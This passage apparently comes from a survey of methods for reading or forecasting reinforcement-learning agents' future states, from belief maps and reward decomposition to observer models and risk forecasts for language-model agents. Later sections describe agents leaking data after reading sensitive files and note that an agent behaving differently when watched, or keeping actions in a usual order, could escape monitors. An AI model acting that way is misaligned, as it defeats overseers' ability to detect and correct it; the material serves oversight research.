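Yau and colleagues' fork example proves that no method based on values alone can work out which states an agent expects in every environment with more than one optimal policy. Their theorem is stated more broadly, claiming that nobody can work this out afterwards in any such environment. But an observer who also knows the layout of the rooms can look up the agent's Q-values in the left room and predict that, if it goes left, it will take the two-point door. The only thing the observer can't work out is how the agent breaks the tie at the fork.

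More generally, anyone with the policy and a simulator can run the policy and record which states the agent visits. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about agents, does this to avoid retraining the agent. If the agent is a neural network, its internal activations may contain information about future states that its Q-values lack. An engineer who kept a complete training log could build the belief map afterwards by applying the update rule to the recorded moves in order. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these methods, because they all use information beyond the Q-values.

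The guarantee that the map matches the Q-values also does not ensure that each entry is correct, because it gives only one equation per row and each row has many entries. The delivery robot earns nothing in S, C or X, so any numbers in those columns give the same total. An engineer who confirms that the map times the rewards equals Q still cannot tell from this whether the entry for the side room is correct. With tables, she can trust that entry to reflect the agent's training, because the agent updated it from the same moves as its Q-values.

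The proof that the map matches the Q-values does not hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues train separate networks to predict the Q-values and the map. Both start with random weights, so the first step of the proof fails. The induction step also fails, because training a network on one state changes its outputs for other states, and the two networks change in different ways. In cartpole, the networks also received different inputs. The Q-network took four exact measurements, while the map network received only which of the 162 boxes the cart's state fell in.

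The deep network's maps for the taxi looked similar to the table's but were fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful corrections to an agent, or to hold the wrong party accountable for an accident.

The map's size is another obstacle. With 500 states and six actions, the taxi task has 3,000 Q-values, but a full map has nine million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest that the map could instead predict human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess.

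### Making the agent choose by its predictions

An engineer could delete a belief map and the agent would behave exactly as before. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, proposed a design in which the agent needs its predictions in order to choose:

Q(s, a) = C(ψ(s, a))

Here ψ is a list of general value functions for readable features, such as fuel used, under the agent's own policy. C is a neural network that combines them into a single Q-value. If C were a weighted sum, this would be the formula for successor features. A network can also represent interactions, such as fuel mattering only when the agent is likely to land safely.

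The agent trains ψ to predict the features and separately trains C to predict the reward, holding ψ fixed while it updates C. Errors in predicting the reward therefore can't turn the "fuel used" output into a prediction of something else. The training is circular, because ψ predicts the behaviour of a policy that itself depends on ψ. Lin and colleagues proved that a table-based version still converges to the best policy if the features distinguish situations well enough and the agent updates its training targets infrequently enough.

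To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they divide the difference in Q-values among the features. Suppose a courier robot predicts its chance of delivering a meal and how fresh the meal will be, and C multiplies the two:

| Route | Chance of delivery | Freshness | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

The robot prefers A by 0.6. Lin and colleagues divide this difference between the features using integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from B's predictions to A's and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Freshness averages 5 on this line, so the 0.4 rise in the chance of delivery contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The chance of delivery averages 0.7, so the fall of 2 in freshness contributes −2 × 0.7 = −1.4. These contributions add up to 0.6, and the method's contributions always add up to the difference in Q-values,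 apart from small numerical errors.

An agent may have dozens of features, so Lin and colleagues also compute a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. If the contributions are +5, +2, +1, −3 and −1, the negative ones total −4, so the +5 is enough on its own.

They compared the design with ordinary deep Q-learning in three domains:

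| Domain | Task | Final performance | Error of the predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft safely | No significant difference | Fell throughout training |
| Cart Pole | Balance a pole on a cart | No significant difference | Rose sharply, then fell |
| Tug of War | Destroy a base in a two-lane strategy game | As good or better | Fell throughout training |

Tug of War, a game built in StarCraft 2, has thousands of possible actions. The self-predicting agent won almost every game with 17 features. An agent with the same network but no training on the features never learned to play, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 numbers without guidance on what they should represent.

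Lin and colleagues measured the error by running the policy many times in simulation and comparing the predictions with what happened. A low error is not always a good sign. In Cart Pole, the error rose as the agent improved, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once, which makes its future very easy to predict. The researchers took their test states from the agent's own runs, so a low average error is little evidence of accurate predictions in states the agent rarely visits.

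The explanations revealed two mistakes that might otherwise have been hard to understand. In Cart Pole, when the cart was about to run off the right end of the track, the agent pushed left, according to the explanation, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, with the cart about to run off the left end, it still pushed left, this time mainly because of the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how much the left boundary mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there.

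In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent had plenty of money to defend its bottom lane, but bought only one building there and lost. It predicted that spending more would protect its base, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent was saving up for an attack in that lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it through the bottom lane, which suggests that it needed to train against a wider range of opponents.

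### What the combining function can hide

The agent computes its Q-values only from ψ, so changing a prediction can change its choice. This makes these explanations more faithful than a belief map, but the real reason for a choice can still stay hidden inside C in several ways.

One limitation is that the contributions don't explain the weights. In the mirror-image Cart Pole state, an engineer can see that the pole's angle outweighed the boundary but not how C came to weigh them that way.

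The division of credit is also partly a convention. If the courier robot's chance of delivery is changed first and then the freshness, the chance of delivery contributes 2.4 and freshness contributes −1.8. Changing freshness first makes these contributions 1.6 and −1.0. Integrated gradients changes both together and gives 2.0 and −1.4. All three divisions add up to 0.6, so the total doesn't determine which one is right.

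The most serious problem is that C may use information in the predictions that has nothing to do with their labels. Suppose the robot's predicted energy use is very slightly higher when a fire door is open. C could learn to use that difference to respond to the door, and the explanation would then give "energy" as the reason. Lin and colleagues' convergence proof does not rule this out, because the features only need to distinguish situations that require different values. An engineer could test for it by rounding the predictions before they reach C. If the agent then played much worse, C had probably been relying on more than the readable part of the numbers.

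### Splitting the value by source and by time

In the simplest kind of embedded self-prediction, the features are the components of the reward. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each component and acts on their sum. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents this way to drive on a simulated highway, with separate Q-values for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each action, a person sees a bar for each component. Because the Q-values are simply added, the bars show how much each component contributes to the total. The agent earned about as much reward as one with a single Q-value.

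Bars like these would distinguish the delivery robot from the side-room robot, even though the two visit the same states equally often. The delivery robot's value comes entirely from points in the depot, and the side-room robot's comes entirely from points in the side room. But the bars do not show when the agent expects its points or what else it will do along the way.

Temporal reward decomposition, a method from Towers and colleagues, shows when an agent expects rewards. It produces lists like the two in the drone example, which distinguished routes with similar Q-values. The network has N + 1 outputs per action. The first N are the expected rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected total of all later rewards. The agent adds these outputs to get the action's Q-value and picks an action in the usual way.

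The agent learns these outputs by shifting its predictions by one place. The first output's target is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later output, except the last, is γ times the previous output in the next state. The last output covers all the remaining time, so its target combines the last two outputs in the next state. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum, but this did not produce the right list, as expected, since many different lists have the same sum.

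The agent can look further ahead without adding outputs by predicting rewards in groups of steps. With groups of two steps, the drone's lists become 0, 0, 3.26 for flying up and 0.95, 1.76, 0.81 for flying down. The contrast is still clear, but the lists no longer show exactly when the agent expects each reward.

Towers and colleagues converted agents that other researchers had already trained on three Atari games. The converted agents learned from the original agents' recorded experience and choices, then continued training in the game. With 25 separate reward predictions, they scored slightly higher than the originals:

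| Game | Original agent | Converted agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324.0 | 1444.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2433.0 | 2756.0 |

These scores come from one training run per game, so they are better evidence that the change did no harm than that it helped. Training was about 10% slower (248 steps per second compared with 274), partly because the original agent had to run as well.

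In these games, the agents are trained with each reward counted as 0 or 1, so an expected reward is also a probability. A chart for Space Invaders shows peaks every eight or nine steps, each marking a likely hit. The earlier peaks are sharp, and the later ones spread out because the agent is less certain about their timing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparing the predictions for "fire" and "do nothing" shows the same reward arriving either now or slightly later, after which the two predictions look alike.

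Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, suggests using a converted agent either to replace the original or to explain it. If it replaces the original, the rewards it reports faithfully explain its actions, because it acts on their sum. It is a weaker explanation of the original agent, because two agents can have the same Q-values and make the same moves while expecting different sequences of rewards. A close match in values therefore does not show that the original had the same expectations.

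Another limit is that rewards more than N steps away all go into one number. For an agent whose only reward comes after a thousand steps, a list of the next forty rewards would be almost entirely zeros.

### Events at each future step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* estimates the probability of each event in a list of readable events at each future step. The method learns the expected discounted count of an event over the next step, the next two steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the one after it, then correcting for the discount, gives the probability of the event at the added step. If the list covers every possible event and each has a fixed reward, these probabilities also give the expected reward at each step.

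In the test, a taxi uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance each time of getting stuck in traffic, which uses the fuel without moving it. It loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel and gains 20 for dropping off its passenger. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi planned to pick up the passenger at around step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10, probably without refuelling. With 9 units, it planned to refuel first and pick up the passenger no earlier than about step 18.

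In another state, the taxi's best action led to a quick pick-up but carried a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. An overseer would want to know this before the taxi set off. The designer could respond by increasing the penalty for running out of fuel.

The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors were substantial. For actions the policy chose, the worst error in the probability of running out of fuel averaged 0.17 over ten training runs. For actions it did not choose, this figure was 0.34, and it was higher still for some other events. Explanations of why the agent didn't do something else depend on the predictions for these unchosen actions. The estimates also tended to be too low, because they started at zero and had not fully converged, so a warning based on them would tend to understate the risk of a rare failure.

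These probabilities are also not the agent's own expectations, because the researchers trained the policy first and then trained separate predictors on its behavior. Like a simulation, this method avoids the value-ambiguity problem by using new experience, but it would not have shown the blackjack agent's exaggerated expectation of going bust.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What a person can read | Does the agent choose by it? | What people must design | Most complex test |
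| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief map | Expected states and actions | No, but it matches the Q-values exactly in tables | A manageable set of states | Taxi on a grid |
| Embedded self-prediction | Expected totals of features | Yes, through a neural network | Features that matter and that people understand | StarCraft strategy game |
| Reward split by source | Expected reward from each component | Yes, through a sum | A reward with meaningful components | Ms. Pacman |
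| Reward split by time | Expected reward at each step | Yes, through a sum | The number and grouping of steps | Three Atari games |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Probability of each event at each step | No | A list of events | Taxi with fuel |

The main drawback of embedded self-prediction is that people have to design the features by hand. Lin and colleagues argue that this is often worth the effort, because the environment's variables may already include useful features, and the alternative is to highlight parts of an image and leave people to guess what they mean. They also point out that an agent could learn well with a single feature equal to the reward, but that feature would explain nothing. Splitting the reward by time needs no hand-made features, which made it easy to apply to Atari games, but a person then has to guess what the agent will do to earn each reward.

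None of these designs gives an overseer everything she would want from a table of expected states. The belief map lists states, but its guarantee doesn't hold in large environments, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. The designs that do determine the agent's choices and work in larger games predict features or rewards instead. Embedded self-prediction comes closest, since an engineer could include "time spent in the side room" among the features, but she would have to think of the side room in advance.

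### Do these explanations help people?

Septon and colleagues tested rewards split by source in two studies, one with the highway and one with Ms. Pacman. They trained several agents with different priorities and asked participants which of two rewards an agent favored, or whether it favored neither. After screening, the first study had 127 participants and the second had 159. Some saw bars for each source of reward alongside still images, while others saw only short videos of the agent. The researchers showed either random moments or those where the agent's choice made the most difference.

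People who saw the bars identified the agents' priorities more accurately in both studies. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities hard to tell apart. For this agent, participants answered correctly 55% of the time with bars for important moments and 44% with bars for random ones. With videos alone, they were right 26% of the time for important moments and 18% for random ones. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

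This is good evidence that people can read the bars, but the test strongly favoured the bars. The question was about the relative importance of rewards, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward by name. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The bars did not make participants more confident or satisfied than the videos did, so people did not seem to notice how much the bars were helping.

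Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a harder task. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and had to work out which goal the agent had:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
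| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The reward summaries consisted of a chart and a sentence written by the language model GPT-4o. Nearly all of their modest apparent benefit came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants identified it about half the time, and they could recognize it by the minus sign because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. For example, they often mistook the surviving agent for the one eating dots, since both expected frequent positive rewards.

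Participants also judged their own performance poorly. They felt confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers based on reward summaries, but only 37% of those answers were correct. The description of the next action was almost as popular as the video, though the description was nearly useless for the task. Asking people whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a bad way to test it.

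The participants were members of the public, and several found the instructions or the explanations confusing. Towers suggests that using the reward charts requires understanding how agents maximize reward over time. Engineers might do better with them, although the 39 participants with some AI experience were no more accurate overall than the other 61.

The summaries could also omit risks that matter for safety. GPT-4o's instructions were to ignore expected rewards close to zero, because many of them were noise. This kept the sentences short and readable, but a small chance of a serious penalty would also produce an expected reward close to zero, so the summary would leave it out.

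The most successful explanation in this study used videos of the agent's past behaviour rather than its predictions. The researchers searched recordings of the agent for a situation like the present one and showed what it did next. This requires no change to the way the agent learns. A record of an agent's behaviour may be more useful than its forecast of its rewards for helping a person recognize what it is trying to do. Neither study tested forecasts of states, and neither Yau and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested their explanations on people.

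## Predicting an agent's future states from outside

An overseer can also forecast an agent's future states from outside, without changing the agent. An overseer who can run the agent's policy can count the states it visits, and one who has only recordings can use them to train an observer model that predicts where the agent will go next.

### Running the policy in a simulator

The direct way to estimate a row of the successor representation has three steps:

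1. Set the simulator to the present state and give the simulated agent a copy of the real agent's memory.
2. Run the policy, adding 1 to the count for the present state, γ to the count for the state one step later, γ² for the state after that, and so on.
3. Repeat this many times and average the counts.

At γ = 0.9, one simulated morning of the delivery robot gives the row 1, 0.9, 8.1, 0 if the robot reaches the depot and 1, 0.9, 0, 8.1 if it takes the wrong door. Nine mornings of the first kind and one of the second average to 1, 0.9, 7.29, 0.81, which is the true row. Because the overseer keeps the separate runs, she can also work out things that can't be determined from the row, such as whether a robot ever visits two given rooms on the same run.

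She needs longer runs to look further ahead and more runs to catch rarer events. To cover 99% of the total discounted weight, each run needs 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99. With 200 runs, the number that Rabinowitz and colleagues used in their mazes, her estimate of the side room's 0.81 would typically be off by about 0.17. If the robot took the wrong door only once in a thousand mornings, she would have an 82% chance of missing it in 200 runs. She would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

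The method also requires the overseer to be able to run the policy as often as she likes and copy the agent's memory. If she starts the simulated agent with an empty memory, it won't repeat mistakes that come from what the real agent has seen. Her simulator must also include everything that affects where the agent goes. If it leaves out the pallet in the corridor, it will predict that the robot reaches the depot, just as the robot does.

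*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a version for language models that does not require simulating the users. Developers take the openings of real past conversations, with identifying details removed, have a new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. This gives an expected rate of misbehaviour that they can publish before release and later compare with the rate users encounter. However, the forecast covers only the next reply. Earlier models also helped shape those conversations, so the sample can miss situations that only the new model would bring about.

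### Learning to predict agents from their behaviour

If another company owns the agent, the overseer may be unable to run it at all. ToMnet, the observer network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built, needs only recordings of behaviour. The name is short for "theory of mind network", after the human ability to work out what others believe and want. It has three modules:

- The character net reads recordings of the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a few numbers that describe what kind of agent it is.
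- The mental-state net reads the current episode so far and summarizes what the agent may have in mind now.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the present state. It outputs the probabilities of the next action, the objects the agent will take, and three successor representations, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

Each successor representation is a map of the maze whose entries sum to 1. To train the network that predicts these maps, the researchers recorded which squares an agent visited after a given moment, discounted the visits, and scaled them to sum to 1. The network's penalty was larger when its map gave those squares less weight. The expected penalty is smallest when the map equals the average over all the runs that could follow, so the network can learn this average even though each example shows only one run. The scaling discards the length of the run, so the map shows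 what share of the discounted time an agent will spend in each square but not how soon the episode will end.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of agent in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with randomly placed walls and objects. Blind agents could not see the maze but remembered their previous actions and rewards. Memoryless agents saw a five-by-five window around themselves, and remembering agents had both the window and a memory. In the main test, agents earned the most by first visiting a marked square and then taking a favourite object. ToMnet learned from 120 agents, and the researchers tested it on 120 others.

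After processing five past episodes of an unfamiliar agent, ToMnet produced a different map of future states for each kind of agent, without being given the kind. It predicted that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn, that a memoryless agent would take whatever object it came across, and that a remembering agent would explore the interior and look for the marked square. With an added penalty that forced its summary of an agent's character to be simple, it also separated the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, distinguished by whether they followed walls on the right or the left.

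Both kinds of recording improved the predictions. The table gives the average penalty on the 120 test agents, where lower is better:

| What the observer used besides the present state | Next action | Objects taken | Future squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Current episode | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Past episodes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
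| Both, but with another agent's character summary | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

In the last row, an observer that relied on the wrong agent's history did worse than one with no history. Overseers could face the same problem after an update that changes an agent's policy, because the old recordings would then describe a different agent.

The penalty for future squares was no higher on the test agents (2.04) than on the training agents (2.16), but the test agents were not very different from the training agents. They came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers created the four object preferences by relabelling the objects each network saw. The researchers had also kept only the 20 best of 33 training runs for each kind of agent. The result therefore shows that ToMnet can handle new, competent agents of a kind it was trained on.

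A simpler experiment tested predictions for unfamiliar kinds of agent. Its agents chose among five moves with fixed probabilities, wherever they were. In one population, most agents nearly always made the same move, while agents in another mixed their moves much more. After a single observed move, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that an agent from the first population will repeat it, and a 25% chance for the second. ToMnet's predictions were close to the Bayesian ones for the population it had trained on and less accurate for others. If it had trained on the first population and then observed an erratic agent step left once, it would assign a high probability to the agent continuing left. Training on both populations together largely solved the problem, because the network learned to infer which one an agent came from.

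### A mistake the agent does not foresee

In the mazes where objects sometimes swapped places, ToMnet could see the whole maze, including swaps that the agent missed. Rabinowitz and colleagues modelled one test on a classic experiment with children, in which Sally leaves a toy and Anne moves it while Sally is away. They forced an agent to walk past its favourite object to the marked square and then swapped the objects. The agent became much less likely to turn back if the object's old location was within two squares, where it could see that the object had gone, but if the location was further away, it was as likely to turn back as if there had been no swap. ToMnet predicted the same pattern.

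This is an advantage over reading the agent's own predictions. The agent could learn in training that swaps happen one time in ten, but it could not detect that one had just happened, so even a well-calibrated prediction would put most of the weight on finding the object in its old place. ToMnet could see both the swap and that the agent had missed it, like the night guard who has seen the pallet and knows that the robot hasn't.

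The team also compared many pairs of episodes that were identical except for a swap. ToMnet's maps correctly showed that the agent's next move stayed the same after a swap it hadn't seen, and that the agent corrected itself later. But the maps had no sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view, and they showed distant swaps having some influence on the next move when those swaps had none. An overseer using these maps would slightly underestimate how reliably the agent makes the mistake.

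ToMnet made similar predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. It could have done this without representing beliefs as such, by learning that these agents return to where they last saw the object and ignore changes outside their view. Rabinowitz and colleagues credit the result to training on the behavior of competent agents with limited vision rather than to anything special in the network's design.

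They also trained a version to predict where the agent would report each object to be. This version could forecast a false report from behaviour alone, but its training required examples of the agents' reports. The team doubts this approach will scale, because observers rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs, and nobody could list every belief in advance.

### When the observer has to remember

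ToMnet's full view of the maze made prediction easier. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, the observer sees only the room the actor is in. The actor starts in a room with keys, passes through a room with distracting balls, and reaches a room where the colour of a box shows which key it needs. The keys may swap places while the actor is on its way back. The observer therefore has to remember the keys' original positions and the colour of the box, with the distracting room in between.

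This observer stores moments from past episodes separately rather than combining them into one summary. It picks out the ten moments of the current episode that best match the present situation and weights them by importance. Its successor representations were closer to the actor's true path than ToMnet's at all three discount factors. In another task, it predicted actors' preferences better than ToMnet, including when it was trained on episodes with three rooms and tested on episodes with five. However, the actors followed a hand-written search procedure, so the experiment is better evidence about memory than about coping with unfamiliar minds.

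### Scoring a described outcome

Both networks need many agents to learn from, but a policy graph needs recordings of only one. To build it, a person describes the agent's situation with a short list of facts, such as "holding an onion" and "the pot is empty". A program then counts how often the agent took each action in each situation and records what happened next. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds "desires", which are outcomes that a person suspects the agent of pursuing. Each desire consists of a set of situations and an action, such as delivering soup when the agent is holding soup and facing the counter.

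The agent's "intention" score in a situation is the probability that it will fulfil the desire from there. The program starts from the situations where the agent can fulfil the desire and works backwards, multiplying by the observed transition probabilities. The program stops each path at the first fulfilment, because otherwise it would compute the expected number of fulfilments instead of a probability. The score is therefore close to an undiscounted successor representation that counts only the first arrival.

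*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on pairs of agents cooking onion soup in the game Overcooked, using 1,500 recorded episodes. An agent standing in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand had a score of only 0.505 for serving, even though it looked ready to serve. The graph helped explain the low score by showing that the other cook, who was close to the dishes, often picked one up, then got stuck holding it and stopped cooking. The first agent therefore gave up serving about half the time and let its partner do it.

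The user also sets a threshold, and the program ignores scores below it. At 0.5, it would explain the agent's behaviour as an attempt to serve soup, but at 0.51 it would give no explanation. Lowering the threshold lets the program explain more of what the agent does but makes the explanations less reliable. The explanations also depend on which desires are listed. In one of the kitchens in the 2024 work, an agent never reached a situation where it could fulfil any of them, so the graph could not explain its behaviour.

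The word "intention" overstates what the score measures. The pass-through robot would score 1 for entering the side room even if its only goal was to reach the depot.

### Observers of language-model agents

The same kind of counting works on the logs of language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a file reader or an email program. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They labelled each step with one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A typical violation was sending data over the network after reading a sensitive file.

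They estimated the probabilities of moving between levels and then computed N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q holds the one-step transition probabilities among the four levels below "violated". This is the successor representation with γ = 1, which is valid here because the agent eventually leaves those four levels for good. Based on their published probabilities, an agent that starts at the safe level would spend an average of about 2.2 steps there, 2.7 at mild, 3.4 at elevated and 5.9 at critical before a violation. The total is about 14 steps, but the average run lasted only 8.3.

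In this model, every agent eventually commits a violation, partly because the model has no state for finishing the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore use the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead fits a chain with separate endings for success and failure, and tests whether the chain's predicted finishing times match the logs. It finds no significant mismatch for any of seven agent frameworks.

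Pooling different tasks can also mislead. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the critical level. The order looks backwards because mild-level agents were disproportionately doing communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each type of task. On 72 test runs, their forecasts flagged 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones.

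The type of task accounts for most of this success. Over all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The agent's behavior may have helped predict when a violation would occur, but it added little to predicting which runs would contain one. The labels are also rough, because they record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether it had removed the data first.

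In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasts transfer between models. They turned logs from twelve datasets into small diagrams showing which types of action can follow which. On customer-service tasks, they trained predictors of failure on one language model's runs and applied them to another's. The predictors scored an average of 0.877 on the model they were trained on and 0.786 on the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every failed run above every successful one. The predictors therefore kept much of their predictive ability on other models.

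The diagrams fit less well when the task changed than when the model changed. A diagram built from one dataset could follow at most about half of the steps in another, while a single diagram built from all four customer-service models could follow every run of each. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape behaviour more than the model does. This is plausible, but the perfect fit is weak evidence for it, because the diagram already contained transitions from all four models and the test did not account for how often each model used them.

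*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) takes an approach closer to ToMnet's. It trains a separate model to forecast a reasoning model's future behaviour from a single written chain of reasoning. The training answers come from querying the reasoning model. The paper found that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that a person reading it would miss.

### What an outside forecast can't show

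All these methods forecast the agent's behaviour without reading its own predictions, and it may not have any. An observer could learn that Yau and colleagues' second blackjack agent stops drawing early without learning that it overestimates the risk of going bust. An engineer who wants to correct the agent needs to know about the overestimate, which the belief map showed. The outside forecast can be better for someone who only needs to know where the agent will end up, because it doesn't necessarily share the agent's mistakes.

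An agent's behavior is harder to predict in new situations, because a policy graph contains no information about courses of action the agent never took in the recordings. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem in a similar model of household and driving agents by giving a small probability to every transition that is physically possible but absent from the logs. This prevents the model from treating an unseen accident as impossible, but the designer chooses that probability instead of estimating it from the agent's behavior. A simulator that includes the new situation can do better, because the policy itself selects the actions.

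If an agent behaves differently when watched, more recordings made while it is watched won't reveal the difference. Suppose a robot stays out of the side room whenever its camera shows a person and goes in whenever the corridor is empty. If an engineer stood in the corridor on every recorded morning, the robot's log would look just like that of a robot that never enters the side room. Any observer trained only on such logs must give both robots the same forecast. An agent can also escape notice by keeping its actions in the usual order. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams would accept such a run even if an adversary had designed it.

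The engineer could use a simulator to test the robot in an empty corridor, but she would have to think of that case, and the result would be informative only if the robot behaved in the simulated corridor as it would in a real one. Testing language models on real conversations removes some of the clues that they are being tested. Comparing the forecast with what happens after release can then reveal that the models behave differently outside the test, if somebody detects the misbehaviour when it occurs.

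## Successor-like representations inside networks that were never given one

A log of a robot's behaviour can't show what the robot would do in situations missing from the log, but the network controlling it may contain information about those situations. If ordinary training leaves a prediction of future states inside a network, an overseer could try to read it without redesigning the agent. There are mathematical reasons to expect such predictions in some networks, and researchers have looked for them in language models and in networks that play games.

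### What temporal-difference learning leaves behind

An agent using TD learning picks up the layout of its environment even when there is no reward to predict. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) proved this for values stored in a table. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms with two squares each. At every step it moves to a random square, which is in the same room 95% of the time. It never earns a reward, so the true value of every square is zero, but its stored values start as random numbers.

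TD learning gradually removes these random numbers, some patterns faster than others. If one square starts out higher than the other in its room, the difference soon disappears, because both squares lead to the same places and so have the same target. If one whole room starts out higher than the other, the difference lasts much longer, because each room's squares take their targets mostly from each other. At γ = 0.9, the patterns shrink like this:

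| Pattern in the starting values | Eigenvalue λ in P | Share left after training for t = 5 | Eigenvalue in M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four squares equally high | 1 | 61% | 10 |
| One room higher than the other | 0.9 | 39% | 5.3 |
| One square higher than the other in its room | 0 | 0.7% | 1 |

Each pattern is an eigenvector of the transition matrix P, with eigenvalue λ, and shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1 − γλ)t). The successor matrix M has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/(1 − γλ), so the patterns that last longest are the leading eigenvectors of M. Partway through training, the robot's values therefore differ between the two rooms, although neither room contains a reward. Monte Carlo learning, which uses totals from whole runs, shrinks every pattern at the same rate and so does not produce this difference.

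This can fail in a neural network. When rewards are rare, the network may predict values near zero by setting its output weights near zero, and its features then stop changing. Lyle and Rowland recovered the result for a network with fixed output weights that makes very many extra predictions from the same features. When they let those weights change, the features developed differently.

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights and features change together. In their main theorem, the network uses TD to learn to predict visits to every state from only a few features per state. They proved that any set of eigenvectors of M other than the leading ones is unstable, so a small disturbance pushes the features away from it. This is a step towards proving that the features either settle on the leading eigenvectors or never settle.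 The theorem assumes real eigenvalues, equal weight on all states, output weights that are always optimal, and features that can change independently for each state. If an agent visits three states in a fixed cycle and has two features per state, the features rotate forever.

However, this network is trained to predict the SR, so it is hardly an example of a network developing one on its own. Le Lan and colleagues also give a formula for other training signals. If the signals form the columns of a matrix G, the features follow the leading directions of MGGᵀ instead of M. For an agent that predicts only its reward, G is the single column R, and MRRᵀ has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, which is MR, the value function. So the formula gives no reason to expect such an agent's features to represent anything except values.

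Some agents also learn to predict their own next features, without any reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these features don't collapse to a constant if training keeps the predictor optimal and treats its target as fixed. When the transition matrix P is symmetric, learning steadily improves a score that is highest for the eigenvectors of P with the largest absolute eigenvalues, although learning can get stuck before the features reach them.

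These need not be the leading directions of M. If a robot switches rooms 90% of the time, the alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of −0.8 in P, which is large in absolute value, but only 0.58 in M. Self-prediction can therefore favour a pattern that has little weight in the SR. *TD-JEPA* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to features that predict many steps ahead under a chosen policy, and connects them to forward-backward representations.

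### Recovering a model from a capable agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment, however the agent was trained.

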